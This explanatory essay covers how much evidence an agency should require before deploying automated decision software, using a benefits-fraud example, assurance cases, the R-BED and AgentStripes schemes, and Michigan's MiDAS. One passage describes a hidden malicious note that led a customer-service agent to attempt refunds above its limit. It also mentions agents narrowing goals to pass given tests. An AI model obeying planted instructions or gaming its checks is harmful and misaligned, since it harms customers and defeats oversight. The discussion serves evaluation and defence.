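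For the benefits agency, Jeffrey's division of labour is still the better starting point. The auditor reports what it checked and how often such a check lets a false claim through. The agency then sets a separate threshold for each use. The same audit might be good enough for software that sends letters to claimants but not for software that stops their payments.

### The threshold formula

Let p be the probability that a claim is true, C the cost of wrongly accepting it and R the cost of wrongly refusing it. Accepting the claim does harm only if it is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Refusing does harm only if the claim is true, so the expected cost is p × R. Accepting is the better choice when

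(1 − p) × C < p × R

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (C + R)

The claim must be more than C ÷ R times as likely to be true as false. The likelihood ratio of the evidence must therefore be greater than C ÷ R divided by the starting odds.

| Cost of wrongly accepting (C) | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed if half of such claims are true | If 1 in 10 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to R | 50% | 1 | 9 |
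| 4 × R | 80% | 4 | 36 |
| 10 × R | 90.9% | 10 | 90 |
| 20 × R | 95.2% | 20 | 180 |
| 100 × R | 99.0% | 100 | 900 |

The legal scholar John Kaplan applied this reasoning to trials in 1968. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* lists his article as one of the two that began using decision theory to model standards of proof. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”* gives his threshold for a conviction as 1 ÷ (1 + Dg ÷ Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di is the harm of convicting an innocent one. This is the same formula, with Di as C and Dg as R.

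Ligertwood, in *The Uncertainty of Proof* (1976), gives two examples of how the relative harm of wrongful verdicts sets the threshold for conviction. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better to acquit ten guilty people than to convict one innocent person. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10 ÷ 11, or 90.9%. In 1972 a committee on English criminal law wrote that convicting the guilty is as much in the public interest as acquitting the innocent. Taken literally, that would lower the threshold to 50%, the usual standard in civil cases.

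Some courts adjust the standard to the stakes. In *Briginshaw v Briginshaw* (1938), an Australian divorce case about alleged adultery, Justice Dixon held that the seriousness of a finding's consequences affects whether the evidence for it is satisfactory. American courts require "clear and convincing" evidence in some civil cases with more at stake, such as fraud and the loss of citizenship.

### The benefits agency's minimum

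Suppose the agency judges that wrongly accepting the vendor's claim would be 20 times as bad as wrongly refusing it. The threshold is then 95.2%. From even odds, no single kind of evidence reaches it:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true | Above 95.2%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own word | 1.11 | 53% | No |
| Independent verification | 4.75 | 82.6% | No |
| A clean adversarial test | 5 | 83.3% | No |
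| Verification and a clean adversarial test | 23.75 | 96.0% | Yes |

The ratio of 5 is based on the assumption that testers find 80% of serious faults, the same rate as the agency's minimum of 16 out of 20 planted faults.

The margin is small, and the last row assumes that the auditor and the testers err independently. If both took their definition of a wrong suspension from the vendor, they could miss the same problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the testers miss whatever the auditor missed. Together, the two checks then pass 5.6% of false claims instead of 4%, the combined ratio falls to 17, and the probability falls to 94.4%. If the chance of a shared error is above about 5%, the evidence falls below the threshold.

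The agency can also lower the threshold by making mistakes less harmful. Jeffrey remarked that a skater who trusts thin ice cannot arrange to fall only partway in, but an agency can often limit its commitment. If it writes to claimants and waits a month before stopping any payment, the loss from a false claim by the vendor might be only 4 × R. The threshold would then be 80%, which independent verification meets without the adversarial test.

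### From a tolerated failure rate to a number of trials

The 299 clean cases for the 1-in-100 claim come from a general formula. To rule out a failure rate of p or more at 95% confidence, a tester needs enough clean trials that a system failing at rate p would get through them all only 5% of the time:

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For small rates this is close to 3 ÷ p, so a limit ten times as strict takes ten times as many trials.

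| Failure rate to rule out | Clean random trials needed | Chance that a system with half that rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 23% |
| 1% | 299 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 22% |

The last column shows the weakness of allowing no failures. Software that wrongly stops 1 payment in 200 has half the error rate the vendor promised, yet it would fail the 299-case test almost four times out of five. Statisticians call accepting a bad system the consumer's risk and rejecting a good one the producer's risk. A test that allows no failures limits only the consumer's risk. To keep that risk at 5% and also pass software with half the permitted error rate 90% of the time, the audit office would need to check about 2,550 suspensions and allow up to 17 errors. Whether the larger test is worthwhile depends on R.

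Confidence describes how often a system at the limit would pass. The probability that the claim is true also depends on which systems the agency might be looking at, so 95% confidence doesn't mean a 95% probability. Suppose half of all vendors are good, with an error rate of 0.2%, and the other half are bad, with a rate of 2%. After 299 cases without an error, the probability that the vendor is good is 99.6%. If the bad vendors have a rate of 1.1% instead, the probability is only 94%, just under the agency's threshold, because vendors who narrowly miss the limit are hard to tell from those who meet it.

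The counts apply only to trials drawn at random from the conditions in which the system will work, and an attacker does not choose at random. Suppose a combination of entries on a claim form stops the software from raising a flag, and 1 ordinary claim in 100,000 contains it. A sample of 2,995 claims has a 3% chance of including at least one such claim, but a fraud ring that learns of the combination will use it every time.

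A change in conditions causes a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that engineers could not use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another. A repair can also introduce a fault worse than the one it fixes, so trusting a repaired program on test evidence alone requires another long test run. If the vendor updates the benefits software every month, an 18-month audit will describe a version that is no longer in use.

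An average error rate can also hide a higher rate in one group. If 5% of suspended claimants are recent immigrants, a random sample of 299 will contain about 15 of them. Even if all 15 decisions were correct, the agency could rule out only error rates of 18% or more for that group, so it would have to sample the group separately.

### Failures too rare to test for

Some systems need failure rates far below anything in the table. A common requirement for passenger aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that this is not excessive, because across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft it still leaves about a 1-in-10 chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

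In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a 1-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years and yield only one failure, which is too few for a reliable estimate.

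Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem, because testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first and leave the rare ones. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 as testing continued. This less than fourfold improvement took almost 12 times as much testing. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of operation.

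Littlewood and Strigini also approach the question with Bayes' rule. If an observer knows nothing about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without one is only 50%. To expect a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test, the observer would practically have to expect them before the test.

A developer's good record could justify only part of that belief. After n successful projects and no failures, an observer who started with no opinion should expect the next to succeed with probability (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes give 92%, and it takes 19 to reach the benefits agency's threshold of 95.2%. The formula treats all the projects as equally difficult. Combining the record with failure-free testing helps, but Littlewood and Strigini found that the gain is not dramatic.

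Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two or more will fail together only about 3 times in a trillion. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. If the failures aren't independent, Butler and Finelli calculate that the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Ruling out joint failures would take as much testing as the three versions were meant to avoid.

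Software that makes decisions slowly is easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handles one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing to even their 1-in-a-billion requirement would take only about 1.3 years. For benefits software, though, somebody also has to know the right answer for every test case. A caseworker doing one reinvestigation a day would need about 14 years to complete 2,995 cases.

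An agency should therefore not set a minimum that no one can meet by testing. If a failure would be so harmful that it must happen less than once in a million decisions, the agency needs to limit what the software can do, for example by having it recommend a suspension that a caseworker must approve. This lowers C, so the agency does not have to prove an extremely small failure rate.

### The audit risk model

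Financial auditors derive the amount of evidence they need from a different formula. Audit risk is the chance that an auditor approves accounts that contain a serious error. The audit risk model treats it as the product of three probabilities:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a serious error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to stop it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's work misses it. The auditor estimates the first two, decides how much audit risk is tolerable, and solves for the third.

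Suppose the audit office thinks there is an 80% chance that the benefits software alone would wrongly suspend more than 1 claimant in 100, and a 50% chance that the caseworkers' checks would fail to correct this. It will tolerate an audit risk of 5%. The detection risk can then be at most

0.05 ÷ (0.80 × 0.50) = 12.5%

For an error rate of 1 in 100, the audit office needs 207 clean cases to reduce detection risk, the chance of missing the problem, to 12.5%. If it has no reason to trust the caseworkers, control risk is 100%, the permitted detection risk falls to 6.25%, and the office needs 276 clean cases.

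The model's main advantage is that safeguards count, but only if the auditor has grounds for thinking they work. One weakness is that the risks may be connected, since managers who buy poor software may also run poor checks. Another is that the product is the chance that the claim is false *and* the audit comes out clean, whereas the agency wants the chance that the claim is false *given* a clean audit. In this example, the first is 5%. If sound software always passes, the second is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.60), or 7.7%, which is too high for an agency with a threshold of 95.2%. To meet that threshold, the audit office would need 258 clean cases instead of 207.

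### Whose costs count

The formula requires a judgment of how many times worse one mistake is than the other, but it does not require a price for either. A common objection is that some harms have no price. No savings on fraud can cancel out what a family suffers when it cannot buy food for a month, and Srivastava refuses to convert such harms into money. But people who decline to compare the two mistakes still do so implicitly when they set a minimum. An agency that accepts claims at 75% probability is treating a wrong acceptance as three times as bad as a wrong refusal.

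Comparing the costs of error can justify treating people unfairly. Ligertwood gives the example of a man accused of burglary during a spate of break-ins. He has a criminal record, no job and no family to support, so a jury might think that convicting him would do little harm if he were innocent, while acquitting him would do great harm if he were guilty. On that comparison, the jury could convict him on slight evidence, which courts have never allowed. Laurence Tribe, one of the first critics of this approach, argued in *Trial by Mathematics* that mathematical methods conflict too strongly with other important values for general use in court.

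The agency can answer much of this objection by setting one threshold for each type of decision, so that it never weighs one claimant's worth against another's, and by using the formula only to raise the threshold above a fixed floor. Some actions may still be wrong even when the comparison of costs favours them.

The people who set the threshold rarely suffer if it is too low. Fraud comes out of the agency's budget, but a wrongful suspension mostly harms the claimant. If the agency counted only its own expenses, such as handling appeals, it might set C at 2 × R instead of 20 × R. The threshold would then fall from 95.2% to 66.7%, and independent verification alone would be more than enough. No calculation can show which ratio is right. Rudner thought objectivity requires people to be precise about their value judgments. An agency could apply this by publishing its ratio before it sees the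 evidence and asking claimants' organisations to challenge it.

Louis Kaplow's *Burden of proof* describes another cost, which arises because people adjust their behaviour to the standard of proof. A low standard deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones that resemble them. If the agency stops payments on weak evidence, some people who are entitled to a benefit may never apply, and no count of wrongful suspensions will include them.

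### Guessed probabilities and the harm of delay

The starting probability of 50% is invented, and a real agency would often have little basis for a better figure, but it may not need one. With a combined likelihood ratio of 23.75, the claim clears the 95.2% threshold if the starting probability is at least 46%, so the agency only has to judge whether such claims are true at least about half the time. If it thinks the starting probability is closer to 30%, the evidence raises the probability to only 91%, and the agency should ask for more evidence.

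The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule that doesn't use starting probabilities at all. His minimax rule is to choose the policy whose worst expected cost is lowest. The costs here are in units of R, leave out the cost of the tests themselves, and assume independent errors:

| Policy | Expected cost if the claim is true | If it is false | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 0 | 20 | 20 |
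| Accept after independent verification | 0.05 | 4 | 4 |
| Accept after verification and a clean adversarial test | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Never accept | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Wald's minimax rule also favours requiring both checks. But if there is a 10% chance that the checks share a blind spot, the worst case for that policy rises to 1.12, and never accepting becomes the better choice. Jeffrey objected that minimax is extremely pessimistic, because it is right only if nature is trying to make things as bad as possible. He accepted that such caution is sometimes wise but said nobody had explained when. One plausible case is a system that people will attack, because a fraud ring looks for the conditions in which the system performs worst.

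Collecting more evidence takes time, and waiting can do harm. Suppose the audit office has verified the vendor's claim, so the probability that it is true is 82.6%. If the agency refuses now, the expected cost is 0.83 × R. If it commissions the adversarial test and accepts after a clean result, the expected cost is 0.70 × R, which comes from the false claims that the testers miss. The test therefore saves 0.13 × R. If the testers' fees and continued fraud during the test cost more than that, the agency would do better to refuse at once. The agency could also accept immediately but write to claimants before any suspension, which cuts C to 4 × R. This option also has an expected cost of 0.70 × R, without the wait for the test.

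## Attaching evidence requirements to claims

The claim "this software is safe to use" is too vague to test against a threshold such as 95.2%, so an agency first has to divide it into statements that could turn out false and set a minimum for each. One such statement is the vendor's claim that at most 1 in 100 suspensions is wrong. But software could meet that limit and still wrongly suspend 1 recent immigrant in 10, or stop a family's payment before the family received its letter.

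### Five parts of "safe to use"

A complete requirement states the claim, the version it applies to, the lowest acceptable tier, the threshold, the amount of evidence and when that evidence lapses. For version 4 of the benefits software, the agency might set these minimums:

| Claim | Lowest tier | Least evidence | Lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. At most 1 in 100 suspensions is wrong | Independently verified | No error in 299 random suspensions | After 12 months, or when the vendor changes the model |
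| 2. At most 3 in 100 are wrong in any large group, such as recent immigrants | Independently verified | No error in 99 random suspensions from each group | After 12 months, or when the vendor changes the model |
| 3. The software suspends nobody while a data feed is broken | Adversarially tested | Outside testers find at least 16 of 20 planted faults and cannot cause a suspension during a simulated breakdown | When anyone changes the feeds, or after a major change to the model |
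| 4. No payment stops until the claimant has had a month to reply | Independently verified | An outside assessor tries to force 299 early stops, and none succeeds | When the agency changes its payment system |
| 5. The agency restores at least 95 in 100 wrongly stopped payments within ten days of an appeal | Corroborated | At least 100 cases from each of two advice charities with no clients in common | After 12 months |

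The fifth part has a lower evidence tier because a late repayment does less harm than a wrongful suspension. The second part has a looser limit than the first because small groups provide few cases to check.

A list like this can be too short or too strict. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, a system in which language models check other AI agents' work, one model checks each list of requirements for both faults. It looks for a case where every requirement would be met although the claim is false, and a case where a requirement would not be met although the claim is true. The table has both faults. All five parts could hold while the software exposes claimants' bank details, so the agency needs a sixth part on privacy. Software that switches to a reliable backup feed would fail the third part even though it is safe, so the agency should forbid only suspensions based on data from a broken feed.

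The vendor shouldn't write the list, since a vendor could leave out whatever its product does badly. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* derives the requirements for the final result from the task, without using the agent's account of what it did, so an agent can't narrow its goal to passing the tests it was given. Each requirement also specifies whether a record of the work is enough or someone must inspect the result. For the fifth part of the benefits claim, the record is a log entry that a payment has resumed, and the result is money in the claimant's account.

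In a trial on computer tasks, the system had to pick the best of five attempts. On the 36 tasks with both successful and failed attempts, it chose correctly on 30, compared with 24 when the same language model scored written transcripts. Dividing claims may not have caused the improvement, because the new system could also inspect the finished files. It also got credit if a successful attempt tied for first place, which can favour a method that produces many ties.

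People often use evidence for one part of a claim to support another. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026) gives each kind of evidence about recruitment software a "claim ceiling", the strongest claim it can support. For example, a test showing that software copies details from résumés into the right fields doesn't show that it finds all the suitable applicants. None of the 40 works that Zhao and Wei coded directly tested privacy. The 40 are not a representative sample, but an employer claiming that its software is suitable for hiring would find little in them to support the privacy part of that claim.

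Dividing a claim into parts also raises the standard each part must meet. If five parts each have a 95% probability of being true, the probability that all five are true is between 75% and 95%, and it is 77% if the parts are independent. To reach 95.2% for the whole claim, the agency would need about 99% for each of five independent parts.

### Assurance cases and recorded doubts

Engineers use an assurance case to set out how the parts of a claim and their evidence lead to a conclusion. At the top is a claim about a system in a defined setting, such as "version 4 is safe for suspending payments at this agency". Below it are the five parts and the reasons for thinking they are enough, and below each part is its evidence. A reader can then see, for instance, that the first two parts both rely on the same caseworkers' judgement of which suspensions were wrong. Standards and regulations require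 assurance cases in several industries, including cars, rail signalling, nuclear power and defence, according to Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*

People who write an assurance case tend to favour evidence for what they already believe, and this bias has contributed to severe accidents. Many therefore record reasons for doubt, called defeaters, next to the argument. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a tribunal's finding that 5 in 100 suspensions were wrong. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, but it leaves open whether the claim is true. An example is the discovery that the auditor took its definition of "wrong" from the vendor.

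*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a framework by Bloomfield and Rushby, makes the search for defeaters systematic. The search can include writing a counter-case, which argues for the opposite conclusion. The case is complete only when someone has explicitly accepted any remaining doubts.

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, drew on 46 papers to work out what a record of a doubt should contain. One of their examples concerns the claim that a drone can fly safely in current wind conditions, "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes". A record based on their main headings might look like this for the benefits software:

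| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Doubt | Caseworkers may agree with a suspension because they know the software flagged the claimant |
| Who raised it, and how | An adviser from a claimants' charity, while reviewing the audit plan |
| What it affects | The evidence for parts 1 and 2, version 4 |
| Why it matters | The audit could miss many wrong suspensions |
| Response | The audit office mixed in claimants without a flag and did not tell caseworkers which were which |
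| Remaining risk | Caseworkers may guess from the file |
| When to reconsider | If the agency changes the layout of its files |

Gohar and colleagues also recommend keeping the arguments on each side, including doubts that reviewers rejected. Without them, a later auditor can't tell whether the team considered a problem and answered it or never thought of it. The researchers tried the cards on two systems but haven't yet studied how well other people can use them.

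Engineers disagree about whether resolving a doubt only restores confidence in an argument to its earlier level or raises it above that level. Each view can be right in some cases. Hiding the flags from caseworkers removes one reason to distrust the audit, without making its result any stronger than if nobody had raised the doubt. But a thorough search that finds ten doubts and answers them all makes it less likely that a serious one remains. As with a clean adversarial test, the size of that gain depends on how likely the search was to find a problem.

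### How R-BED decides what a claim may support

R-BED turns evidence into permission to operate through fixed rules. It is an untested proposal by one author. Srivastava gives each important claim one of four statuses:

- **Supported (bounded):** adequate evidence supports the claim, but only for the tested versions, population, period and conditions.
- **Refuted:** evidence shows that the system violates a required condition.
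- **Unresolved:** crucial evidence is missing or inadequate.
- **Not applicable:** a written justification explains why the claim doesn't apply.

R-BED grades who produced the evidence from I0 to I3, and how well anyone has shown that a safeguard works from L0 to L3.

| Level | Producer of the evidence | Level | What is known about the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| I0 | The team that builds or runs the system | L0 | It exists |
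| I1 | A separate team under the same management | L1 | A reviewer has approved its design |
| I2 | An independent unit of the same organisation with its own reporting line | L2 | It met thresholds set in advance when someone tested it |
| I3 | An outside party with no commercial dependence on the result | L3 | A party at I2 or I3 has verified the test evidence |

A team that tests its own safeguard can raise it no higher than L2. If the possible harm is severe or irreversible, the safeguard must reach at least L2 to count, and the evidence can't all come from I0. Because an unresolved claim never counts as safe, the operator can't fully deploy the system while a claim tied to such a harm is unresolved. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system. If only refuted claims blocked deployment, a vendor could improve its chances of deployment by not testing.

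Srivastava demonstrates the rules on an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. In 3 of 20 tests, a malicious note hidden in a document led the agent to attempt a refund above its limit, which refutes the claim that such notes can't override the refund policy. In 25 further tests that forced the agent to attempt an oversized refund, none went through. However, at the confidence level Srivastava uses, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13.7%, which is above the 10% maximum set in advance, so the claim that the system blocks oversized refunds is unresolved.

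The developer then adds a check on the server that the model can't influence, and an independent reviewer forces 60 more attempts. None goes through, so the upper limit falls to 6.0% and the claim becomes supported. Another claim, that no unauthorised refund is ever completed, still has no evidence from live operation, so R-BED permits only a pilot on 5% of customer requests for 30 days. Srivastava points out that the 5% cap limits only how many people a failure can reach, so the pilot also needs safeguards that prevent the harm itself. For the same reason, a benefits agency that acted on only 1 flag in 20 would still owe those claimants a month's notice.

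The example doesn't explain how to support the last claim. No number of successful tests can show that something never happens, so the developer would have to either support the claim with an analysis of the server check's design or restate it as a maximum rate. R-BED's rules also check only the record, so, as Srivastava acknowledges, a system can satisfy all of them and still be unsafe if the tests were poor.

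### When a change makes evidence lapse

A fixed expiry date is a crude way to keep evidence current, because software can change the day after an audit or stay the same for years. R-BED gives each piece of evidence a review date and, if needed, an expiry date, but also lists the components it depends on. When a component changes, the effect on the evidence depends on how important that component is to it and how large the change is:

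| Importance of the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support an existing permission until a deadline, but it can't support a new permission. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported goes back to unresolved, and whoever authorised the system must reconsider the permission if it relied on that claim.

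Suppose the benefits vendor replaces its model, which is a major change. The evidence for parts 1 and 2 becomes invalid because the model is critical to it. The model is relevant to part 3, so the testers must repeat their tests with broken feeds. The evidence for part 4 remains valid because the agency's payment system enforces the month's notice whatever the model does. An agency that relies on safeguards outside the model therefore has less to retest after each update.

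Frequent updates can take a lot of caseworker time under this scheme. If the vendor made a minor change to the model every month, the agency would need 12 audits a year, each covering 299 suspensions, for part 1 alone. If each caseworker completed one reinvestigation a day, the audits would occupy about 18 caseworkers full time. The agency would probably have to limit the vendor to one or two updates a year, even if some of the delayed updates would have reduced errors.

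The vendor also has a reason to call every update a patch, so someone else should classify changes. Srivastava acknowledges that the table doesn't account for many small patches adding up to a large change. Evidence with no listed dependencies needs a retest after any change larger than a patch, which removes the incentive to leave the list blank. But if someone lists nine components and forgets the tenth, a change to the tenth won't trigger a retest.

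### Why an average can hide an untested claim

Suppose the agency scores the evidence for each part of its claim out of 100 and accepts the software if the average is at least 70. The scores are 95, 90, 95, 0 and 90. The zero is there because nobody has tested whether payments wait for a month's notice. The average is 74, so the software passes. If the agency leaves out the untested part instead of counting it as zero, the average rises to 92.5. If the agency instead required each part to meet a minimum score, the software would fail until someone tested the notice period.

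Giving critical parts more weight helps only a little. If the pass mark is 70 and every other part scores 100, an untested part that scores zero causes a fail only when it carries more than 30% of the weight. At most three parts can each carry that much, so no set of weights can ensure a fail whenever any one of four critical parts is untested.

Adding gates also makes it more likely that a sound system will be rejected. If a sound system passes each of five gates 90% of the time and the errors are unrelated, it passes all five only 59% of the time. An agency should therefore keep gates for claims where nothing else could make up for a failure. In the benefits example, prompt repayment can't make up for a month without food, so part 4 should be a gate. The agency might reasonably average measures of convenience, such as how quickly the software loads.

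*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a licence for each use of an AI system, based mainly on gates, which are minimum scores that a deployment must meet. Each deployment is rated from 0 to 100 on five dimensions: risk, alignment with its intended purpose, effects on third parties, human control and auditability. In high-risk settings, every score must meet its threshold, and where safety is at stake, the lower end of each score's margin of error must also meet it. Regulators could choose a weighted average instead for "low-risk administrative deployments". An agency might put benefits software in that category because it looks like office work, and the software would then no longer have to meet every threshold.

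Before any scoring, an evidence sufficiency check tests whether all required types of evidence are present, unaltered and consistent with one another. If something is missing or invalid, the regulator denies permission or refers the case to a person, because a scorer with incomplete evidence may fill the gaps with guesses. To detect alterations, the scheme stores each document's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file.

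Saparning argues that this prevents "paper compliance" and gaming, but that claim is too strong. A hash shows that a document hasn't changed since someone stored it, not that it was true. A vendor that invents a test report can still submit it on time, properly hashed and consistent with its other fabricated evidence. The evidence remains self-attested unless someone else checks it. The proposal also hasn't been trialled, and its formula defines risk as expected harm but approves a system only if the risk score is *above* a threshold. Presumably, a high score is supposed to mean low risk.

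### AgentStripes on 30 repositories

AgentStripes combines an average with gates, and unlike R-BED and Saparning's proposal, it has had a trial. Assessors rate up to 40 capabilities of an AI agent from 0 to 3, such as whether its runs have a limit, and discount each rating if its evidence is weak. The first gate requires basic documentation, working instructions and protected passwords, and the second requires adequate safeguards. The third depends on the weakest evidence for the agent's safety behaviours:

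| Weakest evidence for any safety behaviour | Highest possible level |
|---|---|
| E0 (could not be assessed), E1 (documentation) or E2 (code or configuration) | 2 |
| E3 (the developer's own runs, after an integrity check) | 4 |
| E4 (a published test suite anyone can re-run) or E5a (the assessor's own tests) | 6 |
| E5b (tests independent of both developer and assessor) | 7 |

The third gate also prevents developers from moving up the scale just by improving their documentation. Without it, they could do so because a strong safeguard that appears only in documentation earns a credit of 0.50 toward the average, slightly more than the 0.47 for an adequate safeguard that assessors can see in the code.

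Naik and colleagues applied the method to 30 public repositories of agent code, using language models as judges. They didn't run the agents, so by their own rules none could exceed level 2. Seventeen agents reached level 1 and one reached level 2. Each of the other 12 could have been at either of two levels, because the judges received only a selection of the repository's files and the necessary evidence was in files left out. Naik and colleagues reported a range for these agents instead of treating the missing evidence as a failure.

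When a new panel of judges looked at the same evidence, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same. When the selection of files also changed, only 11 of 22 did, no better than chance. The judges still mostly agreed on capabilities that both panels could rate, and much of the difference came from capabilities that only one panel could assess. Before an assessment, a benefits agency should therefore fix the list of documents the assessor will see, and it should publish that list with the result. Otherwise, two careful assessors may reach different verdicts because they saw different documents.

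The thresholds also mattered far more than the weights. In 2,000 random variations of the credits, weights and other scoring settings, the final level changed for at most one of the 30 agents. Lowering the safety gate from a rating of 2 to 1 changed the level for 13. Deciding what counts as an adequate safeguard therefore matters more than deciding whether code evidence deserves 0.70 or 0.75. Naik and colleagues set the safeguard threshold by their own judgement and haven't tested it against actual harm.

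The trial is weak evidence about the method's accuracy because the method's developers ran the trial themselves, revised the rules after seeing the first results, and used judges from one family of models with no human raters for comparison.

### Paperwork, false precision and gaming

Assurance cases can become very large. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses two industrial examples, one with 317 elements for a car's adaptive cruise control and one with 506 for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases, and the barriers they reported to checking how much confidence a case deserves included extra work. A small supplier may not have the staff to maintain hundreds of linked claims, and a reviewer who receives a case that large may read only the summary.

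The benefits agency can avoid most of this by keeping the list short. Five or six claims with a page of evidence each are enough to show what nobody has tested. The agency could also let suppliers reuse evidence that doesn't depend on the customer, such as a test of how the software handles broken feeds. Srivastava doesn't know whether teams could keep R-BED's records at an acceptable cost, and proposes testing this.

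Several methods assign a probability to each piece of evidence in an assurance case and combine them into an overall confidence, which can make the argument look more certain than it is. According to Diemert and colleagues, the researchers Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce published examples of these methods but mostly failed or found the results implausible. The people Diemert and colleagues interviewed preferred qualitative methods. According to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), the developers of *Assurance 2.0* hold that no single measurement can express confidence.

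This objection applies much more to some numbers than to others. "No errors in 299 random suspensions" is an audit result that another auditor can check. "87% confident that the software is safe" may combine a dozen guesses, and a reader can't tell which matter. The threshold calculations for the benefits agency also use guesses, but they show how the decision changes if a guess is wrong. An agency should publish the counts and statuses for each claim, and treat any overall figure as a rough aid to its own thinking.

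Teams can also meet any fixed requirement without serving its purpose. Naik and colleagues warn that a developer could set a limit on an agent's runs so high that it never takes effect, or add an approval step that approves everything by default. Teams can also game a proposed measure of confidence that counts how many defeaters, or recorded doubts, they have resolved. If a team has resolved one of two doubts and the other is serious, it can add eight trivial ones, answer them all and report nine out of ten without resolving the serious one.

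Tests of what a system does are harder to game than checks of whether a feature exists. AgentStripes' higher levels require an agent to stop when a tool keeps failing and to resist at least 20 attempts, unseen by the developer, to insert malicious instructions. But resisting 20 attempts is weak evidence that the agent would withstand a determined attacker.

AgentStripes also limits what a developer can gain by faking test results. Assessors re-run a sample of the developer's tests where they can, and a developer who fabricates test runs without getting caught can reach level 4 at most. The benefits agency could set a similar limit by accepting the vendor's own test results as grounds for sending claimants a letter, but never for stopping a payment.

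## Minimum evidence for a single automated decision

Software that meets every system-level minimum can still decide a particular case on too little evidence. Suppose the benefits software suspends 1,000 claimants. For 900 of them, two separate records indicate a move abroad, and 0.2% of these suspensions are wrong. For the other 100, the software has only an airline booking, and 8% are wrong. In total, about 10 of the 1,000 suspensions are wrong, so the vendor's claim is true. But a claimant suspended because of a booking alone has about a 1-in-12 chance of being entitled to the money. A case-level minimum would stop the software from acting on those 100 files until someone had added more evidence.

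Michigan and Australia both ran systems without an effective minimum of this kind and later had to undo most of the decisions in question.

### Michigan: silence as proof of fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. Former claimants sued, and a December 2020 opinion in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how the system worked:

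1. MiDAS compared the wages employers had paid with what claimants had reported.
2. If it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire.
3. If the claimant didn't reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the result was a finding of intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even from claimants who indicated that they had not meant to give false information.
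4. MiDAS demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.
5. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the state could take tax refunds and then part of the claimant's wages.

MiDAS had no way to determine whether someone had meant to mislead the agency. One plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, and a year later it treated her failure to reply as fraud. It billed her for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. The questionnaire didn't warn claimants that not replying would lead to a fraud finding, although an earlier version had.

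The agency also created many of the discrepancies itself, because it sometimes had only an employer's total for a quarter and spread it evenly over the weeks. For example, a woman might earn $1,300 a week for five weeks, lose her job, and truthfully report no earnings for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. The agency would spread her $6,500 total over 13 weeks, at $500 a week, so she would appear to have hidden $4,000 during the eight weeks she earned nothing.

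A hypothetical example shows how little such a file proves. Suppose that 10% of claimants who worked for part of a quarter underreported their wages. Averaging creates a discrepancy for 95% of those who underreported and 70% of those who didn't, a likelihood ratio of 1.36. If 70% of those who underreported and 50% of those who didn't fail to reply, not replying has a likelihood ratio of 1.4. Together, the discrepancy and the lack of a reply raise the probability of underreporting from 10% to about 17%. The probability of fraud is lower if some claimants underreported by mistake.

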